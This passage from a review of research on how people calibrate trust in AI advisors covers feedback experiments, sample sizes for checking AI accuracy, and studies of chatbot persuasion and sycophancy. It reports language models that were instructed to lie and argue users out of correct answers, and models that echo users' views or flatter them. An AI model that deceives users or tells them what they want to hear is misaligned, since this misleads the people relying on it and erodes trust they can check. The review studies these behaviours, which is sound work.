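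In the second experiment, 162 participants judged only the dots and had to ask for each recommendation, which took one second to load. One group trained on easier images and another on both easier and harder ones. After every 80 images in the main task, half of each group saw a summary of their accuracy on the easier and harder images and the number of times they had asked for help. Lu and Yin gave a similar summary of accuracy in one of their experiments.

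The third experiment, with 65 participants, added the algorithm's own accuracy to everyone's summaries. Half of the participants also got a hint that following the algorithm on every harder image would give them about 70% accuracy on those images. The table shows how often each group asked for a recommendation.

| Group | Requests on harder images | Requests on easier images |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, trained on easier images | 30% | 8% |
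| Second experiment, trained on both | 40% | 8% |
| Third experiment, no hint | 47% | 11% |
| Third experiment, hint | 56% | 17% |

Training on harder images made participants ask for help more often where they needed it. They could not consult the algorithm during training, so they learned how bad they themselves were, averaging 53% on the harder images. The hint had no significant effect on requests. The rates were higher in the third experiment than in the second, but both the summaries and the bonus scheme had changed, so the cause is unclear.

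Liang and colleagues conclude that people relied on the algorithm more as feedback and training taught them more about it. Their tests support this for training but not for feedback. In the second experiment, summaries had no overall effect on requests (p = .62). Among participants who had trained only on easier images, those who saw summaries made fewer requests than those who did not (15% of all images, against 24%).

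Liang and colleagues suggest that these participants used the summaries to follow their own improvement. An occasional high score could have led them to think they were improving even if they were only guessing. Each summary covered 40 harder images, and someone who was guessing would score at least 60% about 13% of the time. Over six blocks, the chance of at least one such score would be better than even.

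Liang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in which participants used report cards to judge which students had received honours. Following a simple rule would have given them 70% accuracy, and the instructions warned some of them that people who tried to beat it usually did worse. Participants departed from the rule more often with feedback than without it.

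Among 73 participants in Liang and colleagues' study who asked for help on an easier image in the first 20 trials, those who saw the algorithm make more errors did not clearly ask for help less often later. Liang and colleagues think this is because participants knew from the start that the algorithm was imperfect. Similarly, *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (2025) reports that showing people the accuracy of both judgmental and algorithmic forecasts can eliminate the effects of feedback.

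### When outcomes mislead

A short run of outcomes can easily favour the worse forecaster. If one of Filiz and colleagues' participants guessed every price movement at random, she would have a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm over five rounds. The chance would fall to about 12% over 20 rounds and 4% over 40.

The same thing happened to real participants in *Algorithm Aversion*. Going by Dietvorst and colleagues' reported sample sizes, 29 of the 90 people who saw both themselves and the model predict 15 MBA students' results did at least as well as the model. They had reason to choose their own predictions, although they would probably have earned more with the model's. In the first airline study, where the model's advantage was much larger, only 7 of 99 people had done at least as well as the model after ten predictions.

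Good advice can also turn out badly by chance. The price in Filiz and colleagues' experiment had a random component, so even the best possible forecast was wrong 30% of the time. A participant who knew this had no reason to think less of the algorithm after a wrong forecast. People seem to react to bad outcomes anyway. In an exploratory analysis, Ahn and colleagues found that when following the AI had made participants' estimate for one couple worse, they gave it less weight when judging the next couple. Participants who received no feedback showed no such drop.

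*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* found no immediate loss of trust after an algorithm gave bad advice, but with only 87 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Results may also depend on what the user does with the advice. Suppose a teacher uses an AI to predict which pupils will fail an exam, and gives extra lessons to the ten it picks out. If eight of them pass, the AI may have been wrong about those eight, or the lessons may have worked. If she judges the AI by the results alone, she will trust it less when her lessons work, because its predictions will look wrong.

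### When outcomes come late

Ahn, Dietvorst, Filiz and their colleagues all showed participants the outcomes during their experiments, and none of them varied the delay, so their results don't show how much people would have learned if they had waited months for the outcomes. But there are several reasons to expect delay to make learning harder, even if every outcome eventually arrives.

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot in October how to grow garlic, and in July she digs up bulbs the size of marbles. By then she may have forgotten whether the chatbot told her to plant the cloves 5 cm apart or 15 cm. She may also misremember how convincing the advice sounded, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it (hindsight bias).

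A gardener could calculate how much forgetting slows her learning about an advisor. If she misrecords some outcomes, counting right advice as wrong or the reverse, the agreement formula for two-option questions gives the advisor's apparent accuracy once the share of outcomes she records correctly replaces the user's own accuracy. If she misrecords one in five, she learns no more from the outcomes than she would by comparing the advice with her own answers if she were right 80% of the time. She would then need about 130 outcomes from each of two advisors to tell 80% accuracy from 60% by the same standard as before, compared with about 40 if she recorded every outcome correctly.

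A long wait leaves more time for other causes to affect the outcome. If a gardener follows a chatbot's advice and her crop fails, the cause might be a dry spring or late planting. If she blames the weather for every failure and credits the chatbot for every success, her mistakes will favor the chatbot, and seeing more outcomes won't correct her estimate of its accuracy.

Meanwhile, she has to make other decisions, and by July she has planted onions and leeks on the same chatbot's advice. Suppose 30% of its advice is bad and she would stop using it after three failures. If she saw each outcome immediately, she would stop after ten decisions on average. If each outcome arrived 30 decisions late, she would stop after 40 on average, having followed about 12 pieces of bad advice instead of 3.

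### How many answers to check

A user who can't see every outcome may still be able to check a few answers by looking them up or asking an expert. How many she needs to check depends on what she wants to know.

Suppose she checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that she can't reject with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

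(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty checks without an error therefore put the upper bound on the error rate at about 5%, and 300 put it at about 1%. After ten clean checks, the approximation gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so the AI might still be wrong a quarter of the time. If she finds one error in 60 checks, the bound rises from about 5% to just under 8%.

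The 95% describes how reliable the method is. It doesn't mean she should be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%, because that also depends on what she believed beforehand. A user who started at Beta(8, 2) would reach Beta(68, 2) after 60 clean checks and would still see a 13% chance that the error rate is above 5%.

She needs more checks to tell a good system from a slightly better one. Suppose she wants to show that an AI's accuracy is above some minimum p₀ when it is really p₁. She accepts a 5% risk of approving a system that only reaches the minimum, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that is as good as p₁. The number of checks is approximately:

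n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

| Accuracy she wants to rule out | True accuracy | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | about 25 |
| 80% | 90% | about 80 |
| 90% | 95% | about 180 |
| 98% | 99% | about 990 |

To tell 95% from 90%, a user who checks ten answers a week would need more than four months.

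These figures all assume that she chooses answers at random. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. 800 of them are to easy questions, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 200 are to hard questions, and 40% of those are wrong. Its overall error rate is 8.8%. If she checks 60 answers to easy questions only, because those are the quickest to look up, she has a 55% chance of finding no errors. If she checks 60 answers at random, that chance is about 0.4%. If she checks only answers that look suspicious, she will probably think the chatbot is worse than it is.

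A simple way to choose answers at random is to roll a die after each one and check that answer if a six comes up. She should do this separately for each subject she cares about, and her checks have to be reliable. If she notices only 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, 60 checks that find no errors put an upper limit of about 6% on the true error rate, instead of 5%.

### Known answers and written records

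Some users can get outcomes without waiting by asking questions whose answers they already have. Ana, who can't read Polish, could have the chatbot translate 60 old Polish emails that a human translator has translated into English, then compare the two versions. She needs only English to notice that one version promises delivery in May and the other in March.

Dietvorst and colleagues did something similar. Their measure of MBA students' success included promotions and raises two years after graduation, but participants saw the results immediately because the students had graduated long before. A company could likewise use its own past cases to test an AI.

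The known cases have to resemble the ones the AI will face. Ana should draw her emails at random from the archive, since sentences from a Polish textbook would probably be easier than a complaint full of abbreviations. The answers to published questions may also have been in the model's training data, so the AI could reproduce them without being able to answer new questions of the same kind.

When there are no past cases to use, a prediction log can prevent some of the damage from delay. The gardener would write down the date, the advice, what she would have done without it, and what she did. She would decide in advance what counts as success, such as bulbs at least 5 cm across. In July she could compare the result with the advice she had recorded. She couldn't tell from the log whether the dry spring was to blame, but she would see that she had planted the cloves three weeks later than the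 chatbot advised.

If the AI gives probabilities, a user can also score them from her log. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. An AI that always gives them a 70% chance will average 0.21, and one that always says 100% will average 0.30. Ahn and colleagues mainly used the absolute difference, although they also used the squared one. The absolute difference would average 0.42 for the first AI and 0.30 for the second, so a user who scored her log that way would come to trust the overconfident AI more.

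## Do people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps being wrong?

Unlike most algorithms in advice experiments, a chatbot can defend its answers. A good argument for a wrong answer might keep users from noticing that the chatbot is unreliable, while a bad one might reveal this even to users who never learn whether its answers were correct. Jones and colleagues ran four relevant experiments, varying how often an advisor was right and, in some, whether participants learned if it was right.

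### Five conversations

The 30 reasoning questions that participants answered alone had two options each and covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was about what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the water (it goes down). The students in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

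In the first three experiments, participants went on to discuss five questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to defend, asked it to build rapport and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so anyone who ended up choosing the advisor's answer had switched. The share who did so is a switch fraction. Participants with outcome feedback saw the right answer after each conversation.

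The table shows the switch fractions for the fifth conversation. The third experiment also included participants who got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the fourth compared GPT-5 with human advisors.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Advisor right in all of the first four | Right in half | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
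| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: hint only | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: hint only | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

### Switching with and without feedback

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. The advisor's answer to it was right about half the time, regardless of its earlier record, so differences between the groups should reflect what participants had learned about the advisor.

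The 123 students in the first experiment, who got feedback, switched to the advisor's answer much more often when the advisor had always been right than when it had always been wrong (p = .005). The group whose advisor had been right half the time fell in between, though its switch fraction did not differ significantly from either of the others. But when the advisor that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of participants abandoned their own correct answer.

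The 128 students in the second experiment got no feedback, and the advisor's record made no detectable difference. An advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them.

The two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or no feedback. To make students harder to persuade on the fifth question, they chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students had been 95% confident in these answers on average, and switching always meant giving up a correct answer. With feedback, 67% switched to the advisor's answer when the advisor had always been right before, and 21% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, slightly more students switched when the advisor had always been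 wrong, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This result does not rule out some learning without feedback, because the two groups that had conversations without feedback included only 97 students in total. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 30 points in favour of the always-wrong advisor to 10 points in favour of the always-right one. Even a 10-point advantage for the always-right advisor would be much smaller than its 46-point advantage with feedback.

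### Conversations and hints

About half of the students in the third experiment saw a single message from "The LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The message named one answer as correct and gave no reasons. In the fifth round, 17% of these students switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

With feedback, students who saw hints also learned from the advisor's record. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may learn how well an AI's answers predict the right ones, as they would with any other cue, without forming a relationship with the AI. The evidence for this is mixed. The advisor's record did not have a significantly larger effect on switching after conversations than after hints (p = .57), but it did have a larger effect on how far participants' confidence moved, with a difference of 37 points after conversations and 18 after hints (p = .049).

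The comparison is also flawed because the instructions described the message as "a hint from an experimental AI assistant", while students in the conversation groups expected to talk to "an advisor". Some students may have ignored the hints because "experimental" made the AI sound unfinished.

Jones and colleagues also analysed the transcripts of all four experiments and found that, of the tactics the models used, flattery was the most consistent predictor of successful persuasion. Participants were more likely to switch if the model complimented them in its first message, even after allowing for how they had opened the conversation. The experiments did not randomise flattery, so it may not have caused the switching. It also can't be the main source of the models' influence, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were both very persuasive on the same questions, though GPT-5 flattered participants in 8%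 of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

### Trust that starts high

Participants relied on the advisor heavily from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, which used adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. After four conversations in which it had been right every time, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. After four in which it had been right only twice, it persuaded 55%. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, their reliance did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

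Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained". Under the Beta model, this could happen even if people learn equally well from successes and failures. Suppose a participant starts at Beta(8, 2), expecting the chatbot to be right 80% of the time. Four right answers raise her estimate to 12 ÷ 14, or 86%, and four wrong ones lower it to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. The failures change her estimate four times as much because she already expected the successes.

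But some of their results suggest that people can gain trust too. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, the 83% is a poor baseline, because GPT-5 usually defended the right answer in those first conversations but did so only half the time in the fifth. In a fairer comparison, the switch fraction rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041), although another version of the comparison gave p = .098. In the third experiment, the always-right advisor persuaded 67% of students who had feedback and 38% of those who did not. Learning that the advisor had been right therefore seems to have made students rely on it more when they were sure of their own answers.

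Some of that increase may have come from students learning that their confident answers could be wrong. They had answered two of the first four questions confidently but incorrectly, so feedback gave them a reason to doubt their answer to the fifth. This can't explain the result in the other group, where students learned the same thing about themselves but feedback made them rely less on an advisor that had always been wrong.

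Human advisors started with less influence than GPT-5. In the fourth experiment, the advisors were other participants, and Jones and colleagues told them which answer to defend, as they did with GPT-5. In the first conversation, they persuaded 50% of the participants who disagreed with them. In the fifth, advisors who had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 51%.

Participants noticed when human advisors had always been right. Asked to rate how often an advisor had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave these humans 2.8 and GPT-5, with the same record, 2.4. Yet they rated GPT-5 as more reliable, at 5.4 compared with 4.3 for the humans. The humans' explanations may have made them seem less reliable. Even when defending the right answer, the humans made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. For example, one said that Mount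 Everest was less than a mile tall.

A general preference for machines is a less likely explanation. Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person, and 53% of those who talked to a person thought it was an AI. That 53% switched about as often as those who thought they were talking to a person.

### Errors that participants noticed

Participants resisted some wrong answers without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from all four experiments, before the advisor had a track record. When a language model disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 82% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 60% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. In the fifth conversations where the model could argue for either the right or the wrong answer, the figures were 81% and 78%.

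The gap was larger in the first conversations mainly because participants were more confident about those questions. Jones and colleagues estimate that being right gave the model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when a participant was 50% confident and 17 points when a participant was 90% confident. Almost all of this advantage arose because participants who were right became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose, whereas those who were wrong were persuaded almost as easily when they were confident as when they were not. These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests.

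Students seem to have caught some errors by reading the model's arguments. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted the model's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With bare hints, which came without an argument, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

Some wrong answers were also hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full. The correct answer is day 9, and a model that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations in which they defended a wrong answer and in only one of 1,467 in which they defended a right one.

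Participants' final ratings also reflected some of the errors. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated how often the advisor had been incorrect. They gave it 3.0 out of 7 if it had always been right and 4.0 if it had always been wrong, but also 4.0 if it had been right half the time. Their ratings of how likely they would be to follow the advisor in real life did not differ significantly.

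In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as less persuasive and more deceptive than the always-right one, but their estimates of how often each advisor was wrong did not differ reliably. Both experiments therefore suggest that some students sensed a problem, but not that they could identify it consistently. This did not make them less likely to switch in the fifth conversation of either experiment.

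Even participants with feedback sometimes relied on an advisor they said they distrusted. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. They had been very unsure of their own answers, so they may still have thought the advisor's answer was the better guess. They also had little idea why it was wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9, although the advisor was following instructions to mislead them.

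### Why the advisor's record was hard to see

Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had answered two of them confidently and correctly and two confidently and wrongly. An advisor that was always right agreed only with her two right answers, and one that was always wrong agreed only with her two wrong answers. Both agreed with her twice, so she could not tell them apart by how often they agreed. Giving more weight to her more confident answers would have helped only if she was noticeably surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones.

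The conversations could hide even more of the advisor's errors if participants without feedback judged the advisor by the answers they ended up with. In the second experiment, the always-right advisor won 83% of disagreements in the first four conversations, and the always-wrong one won 53%. If participants also kept the two answers that the advisor had agreed with, they would have counted the always-right advisor as correct on about 3.7 of the four questions and the always-wrong one on about 3.1. Starting from a Beta(8, 2) prior, they would have estimated the advisors' accuracy at 83% and 79%, respectively.

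Jones and colleagues suggest instead that participants could reject a wrong answer without losing trust in the advisor because they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. That may be true, but the tally shows that even if participants had counted every disagreement in which they were right, they would still have had very little reason to distrust the advisor.

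The design also helps explain why earlier studies found learning without feedback. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, participants were right about 71% of the time, so accurate advisors agreed with them more often, and they had 500 trials to notice this. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants received numerical estimates of dates. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 looks ignorant even to someone who does not know the exact year, but neither answer to a two-option question is likely to look so absurd. Jones and colleagues add that a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer, which an advisor who only gives numbers cannot do.

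Users would probably notice that a chatbot was this inaccurate more easily outside the laboratory. If 90% of a user's confident beliefs are correct, a chatbot that is always wrong will contradict 90% of them. The experiments are a better guide to questions on which a user's confident beliefs are right only half the time.

It is also unclear how unreasonable the participants were. In the third experiment, nearly half of those who talked to the always-wrong advisor without feedback gave up an answer they had been almost certain about. But across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose someone knows this about herself and thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to her own. The probability that she is right and the chatbot is wrong is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the probability of the reverse is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. When they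 disagree, the chatbot therefore has a 0.36 ÷ 0.47, or 77%, chance of being right, and she should switch. Participants lost by switching because the researchers had picked questions that the participants had answered correctly and told the model to argue against those answers.

### Ordinary errors and repeated sessions

Most chatbots have no instructions to talk users out of right answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied a chatbot with no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that was wrong half the time. For example, it named a mosquito as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths, when the intended answer was the Champawat tigress. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, but the researchers did not show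 them the right answers between questions.

Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, rather than on the answer in front of them. Wrong answers continued to mislead participants even though they could look for better ones. Since every participant saw three right and three wrong answers, the study can't show whether people would have relied less on a worse chatbot.

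Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and people might examine advice more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. Three of the four experiments used students, all from one American university. The fourth used a broader group of American adults, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from students.

Five short conversations in one sitting are also a small sample of anyone's experience with a chatbot. Most research on AI-assisted decisions has the same limitation, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes trials lasting several weeks, but these mostly concern topics such as psychological dependence and users' relationships.

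*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use, following 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. There was no answer key for this advice. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the fifth, and they reported being slightly more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them.

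The students in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback showed no such increase in reliance, but they had less time with the advisor and were already switching to its answers very often at the start. The rise in Akbulut and colleagues' relationship study may also have causes other than repeated use. The topic changed each day, and the averages left out anyone who disliked the chatbot enough to drop out, because only people who completed all five sessions were analysed. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the advice, so a chatbot that gave bad relationship advice might have gained just as much trust.

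## Why does an AI that agrees with its user seem accurate?

An AI can gain a user's trust by agreeing with her, even if this doesn't make its answers more accurate. Lu and Yin tested this with their speed-dating task, in which participants predicted whether a dater would want to see their date again.

### Three equally accurate models

Lu and Yin used a pilot study to choose 20 dates on which at least 80% of people made the same prediction and felt sure of it. The majority was right about 14 of them. In the first experiment, 301 participants judged these dates with help from one of three models. Each model was right about 14 dates, but one matched participants' first answers 45% of the time, another 67% and the third 90%. Participants never learned which answers were right.

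They then judged ten more dates that people tended to be unsure about. All three models now made identical predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from the first 20 dates. Participants switched to the model's answer more often if it had agreed with them more (p = .006). The gap between the groups with the lowest and highest agreement was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). Participants with more agreeable models also gave final answers that matched the model's more often when it was wrong (p = .008). They rated these models as more accurate, competent and reliable.

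But the models that agreed more did so by repeating more of the participants' mistakes. Write a and b again for the accuracy of the user and the AI, and w for the share of questions on which both are wrong. With two options:

agreement rate = a + b − 1 + 2w

The formula for independent errors is the special case where w = (1 − a)(1 − b). For the first 20 dates, the majority and the models were all right 70% of the time, so the agreement rate was 0.4 + 2w. The majority made six mistakes. One model repeated none of them, one repeated three and one repeated all six, so they agreed with the majority on 40%, 70% and 100% of dates. (The measured rates were less extreme because individual participants sometimes departed from the majority.)

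The model that participants trusted least was potentially the most useful to them. When it agreed with the majority, both were always right, and when it disagreed, it was right half the time. A participant could therefore have used its agreement to tell which of her answers were safe to rely on. She couldn't do this with the model that always agreed with the majority.

### When participants learn the model's accuracy

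In the second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 dates, but not which predictions were right. The stated accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the dates. Participants then relied more on the model when its stated accuracy was higher (d = 0.32 for switching), and earlier agreement had no significant overall effect.

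Among participants who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those it had often disagreed with seemed to rely on it more, though the difference was not significant (p = .166). This would make sense, because someone who knows the model's accuracy can estimate her own from how often they agree. If she assumes that her errors and the model's are independent, agreeing half the time implies that she is guessing, while agreeing 80% of the time implies that she is always right and doesn't need the model. Yet participants rated the more agreeable of the two 80% accurate models as more competent and reliable.

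The third experiment again hid the model's accuracy and varied how sure people tended to be when the model agreed or disagreed with them. Pescetelli and Yeung's agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts that people will rely on the model more if it agrees with them when they are sure, and less if it disagrees with them when they are sure. The results only partly fit this prediction. Disagreement when people were sure lowered reliance among participants who had mostly been sure when the model agreed with them (d = 0.27), but had no significant effect among those who had been unsure when it agreed.

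The unsure participants thought less of both the model's accuracy and their own. Lu and Yin found that reliance on the model followed the perceived gap between the two. They warn that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may therefore take too little notice when an AI contradicts one of their few confident beliefs.

This experiment is weaker evidence than the first two. The groups turned out to differ in how often the model agreed with them, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 participants with whom it had agreed on at most eight of the first 12 dates. The experimental conditions affected who met that limit, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

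### Agreement and self-confidence

Agreement can also make users more confident in their own judgement. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) ran a judge-advisor experiment in which participants predicted whether criminal defendants in Pennsylvania would be re-arrested within three years. The researchers recruited 862 people and analysed the 493 who passed the attention checks.

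The first 15 cases included ten hard ones on which two real algorithms, each about 66% accurate, made opposite predictions. The researchers' software chose which algorithm's prediction to show each participant, so that the predictions matched her first answers on one, five or nine of the ten. About half the participants learned the outcome after each case. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback. Varying the payments for different kinds of correct prediction made no detectable difference.

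Among participants who did not see outcomes, those the AI agreed with five times rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those it agreed with once (p < .01). Nine agreements added another 0.17 points, although the evidence for this increase was weaker. Among participants who did see outcomes, Fogliato and colleagues found no effect of agreement on confidence.

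Agreement had little effect on reliance in this study. Without feedback, participants with five agreements switched to the algorithm's answer somewhat more often than those with one, but nine agreements did not increase switching further. The study had only about 80 participants at each level of agreement in each feedback condition, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

The choice of questions may also explain why the result differs from Lu and Yin's. Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions that people felt sure about, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard cases, where participants got only 45% right. A user who does no better than chance can't learn much about an algorithm from its agreement, so these participants had little reason to rely on it more. They also had little reason to become more confident, because the software had picked the algorithm after seeing their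 answers.

### When agreement is evidence

If a user does better than chance and her errors are independent of the AI's, their agreement is evidence that both are right. That evidence is weaker if they learned from the same source, such as a birdwatcher and an app that both learned from the same mislabelled photographs, or if they share a bias. For example, people might overestimate how much looks matter on a date, and a model trained on their guesses would overestimate it too.

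Agreement is also weaker evidence when the AI has seen the user's opinion before it answers. Suppose a user is right about 60% of two-option questions and an AI is right about 90%, with independent errors. They agree on 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% of questions. Now suppose that she includes her own answer whenever she asks, and on a random half of the questions the AI simply repeats it. On that half they always agree and the AI is right 60% of the time. On the other half nothing has changed. So:

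agreement = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 58% = 79%

accuracy = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

The table shows what happens as the AI echoes her more often.

| Questions on which the AI echoes her | Agreement rate | AI's accuracy | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 90% | 93% |
| 20% | 66% | 84% | 83% |
| 50% | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| 80% | 92% | 66% | 64% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 60% |

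A user who treats agreement as accuracy will think the AI has improved from 58% to 79%, when it has become less accurate. If she knew that she was right only 60% of the time, she could tell from the 79% agreement rate that her errors and the AI's were not independent. But if she believes she is right 85% of the time, the formula for estimating an advisor's accuracy from its agreement rate would give her 61% for the AI that never echoes her and 91% for the one that echoes her half the time.

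When the AI disagrees with her, it still has an 86% chance (0.36 ÷ 0.42) of being right, because it never disagrees when it is echoing her. She should therefore take its disagreement seriously even if she has learned to discount its agreement.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Chatbots do echo their users to some extent. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They used three sets of two-option questions about philosophy, politics and language research, each preceded by a user's view. The model took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about 50% of the time. A model would get the same scores if it echoed the user on 43% to 60% of questions and ignored her view on the rest, so echoing half the time is a realistic assumption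 for matters of opinion.

Naveed and Fain found that when a user mentioned a wrong answer to a factual question only once, the model abandoned between 3% and 10% of its correct answers, depending on its instructions. Repeated challenges had a much larger effect. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model's final accuracy was 60% with no special instructions, 82% with instructions to put accuracy first, and 9% with instructions to put agreement first. On a general-knowledge test with no user opinions, accuracy was 53% or 54% under all of these instructions, so the differences came from how the model treated the user's view.

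Sycophancy also affects advice about personal conflicts, where there may be no outcome to show who was right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They selected posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

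Sycophancy is widespread but does not seem to be growing quickly. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 54 models from eight companies and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. It found no significant upward trend among models released since 2024.

Researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Many blame the training stage in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings, since raters may reward answers that agree with them. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) mentions that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering and acknowledged putting too much weight on short-term user satisfaction. However, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of models whose developers published every stage, and concludes that it arises mainly before the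 ratings stage, when models learn from large collections of text and from example answers.

### Does sycophancy raise trust?

Cheng and colleagues found that an AI does seem accurate to users when it agrees with them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants who got a sycophantic AI rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than participants who got a non-sycophantic one, rated its capability and reliability 6% to 8% higher, and were more willing to use it again. The two groups described their AI as objective about equally often.

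In the live conversations, though, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an AI that takes their side more than one that condemns them. They might have trusted a balanced AI just as much as the sycophantic one.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated their trust in the version instructed to put accuracy first at an average of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. Trust in the two versions instructed to be more sycophantic was not significantly higher than trust in the ordinary one. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful, so it may have lost trust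 because of its manner as well as its disagreements.

Tone also affected trust in an experiment by Sun and Wang, in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. When its tone was neutral, people trusted it more if it shifted towards their opinion than if it stayed balanced. When it also complimented them, shifting towards their opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that people noticed strong sycophancy and generally gave their highest ratings to moderate affirmation. Agreement may therefore be most likely to inflate trust when it doesn't look like flattery.

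Some users notice over time that an AI agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the online discussions of ChatGPT analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one user complained that the chatbot said he was correct whenever he pushed back, although he knew he sometimes wasn't. But only about 1.3% of the discussions described sycophancy as a problem for trust.

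### Does sycophantic advice make decisions worse?

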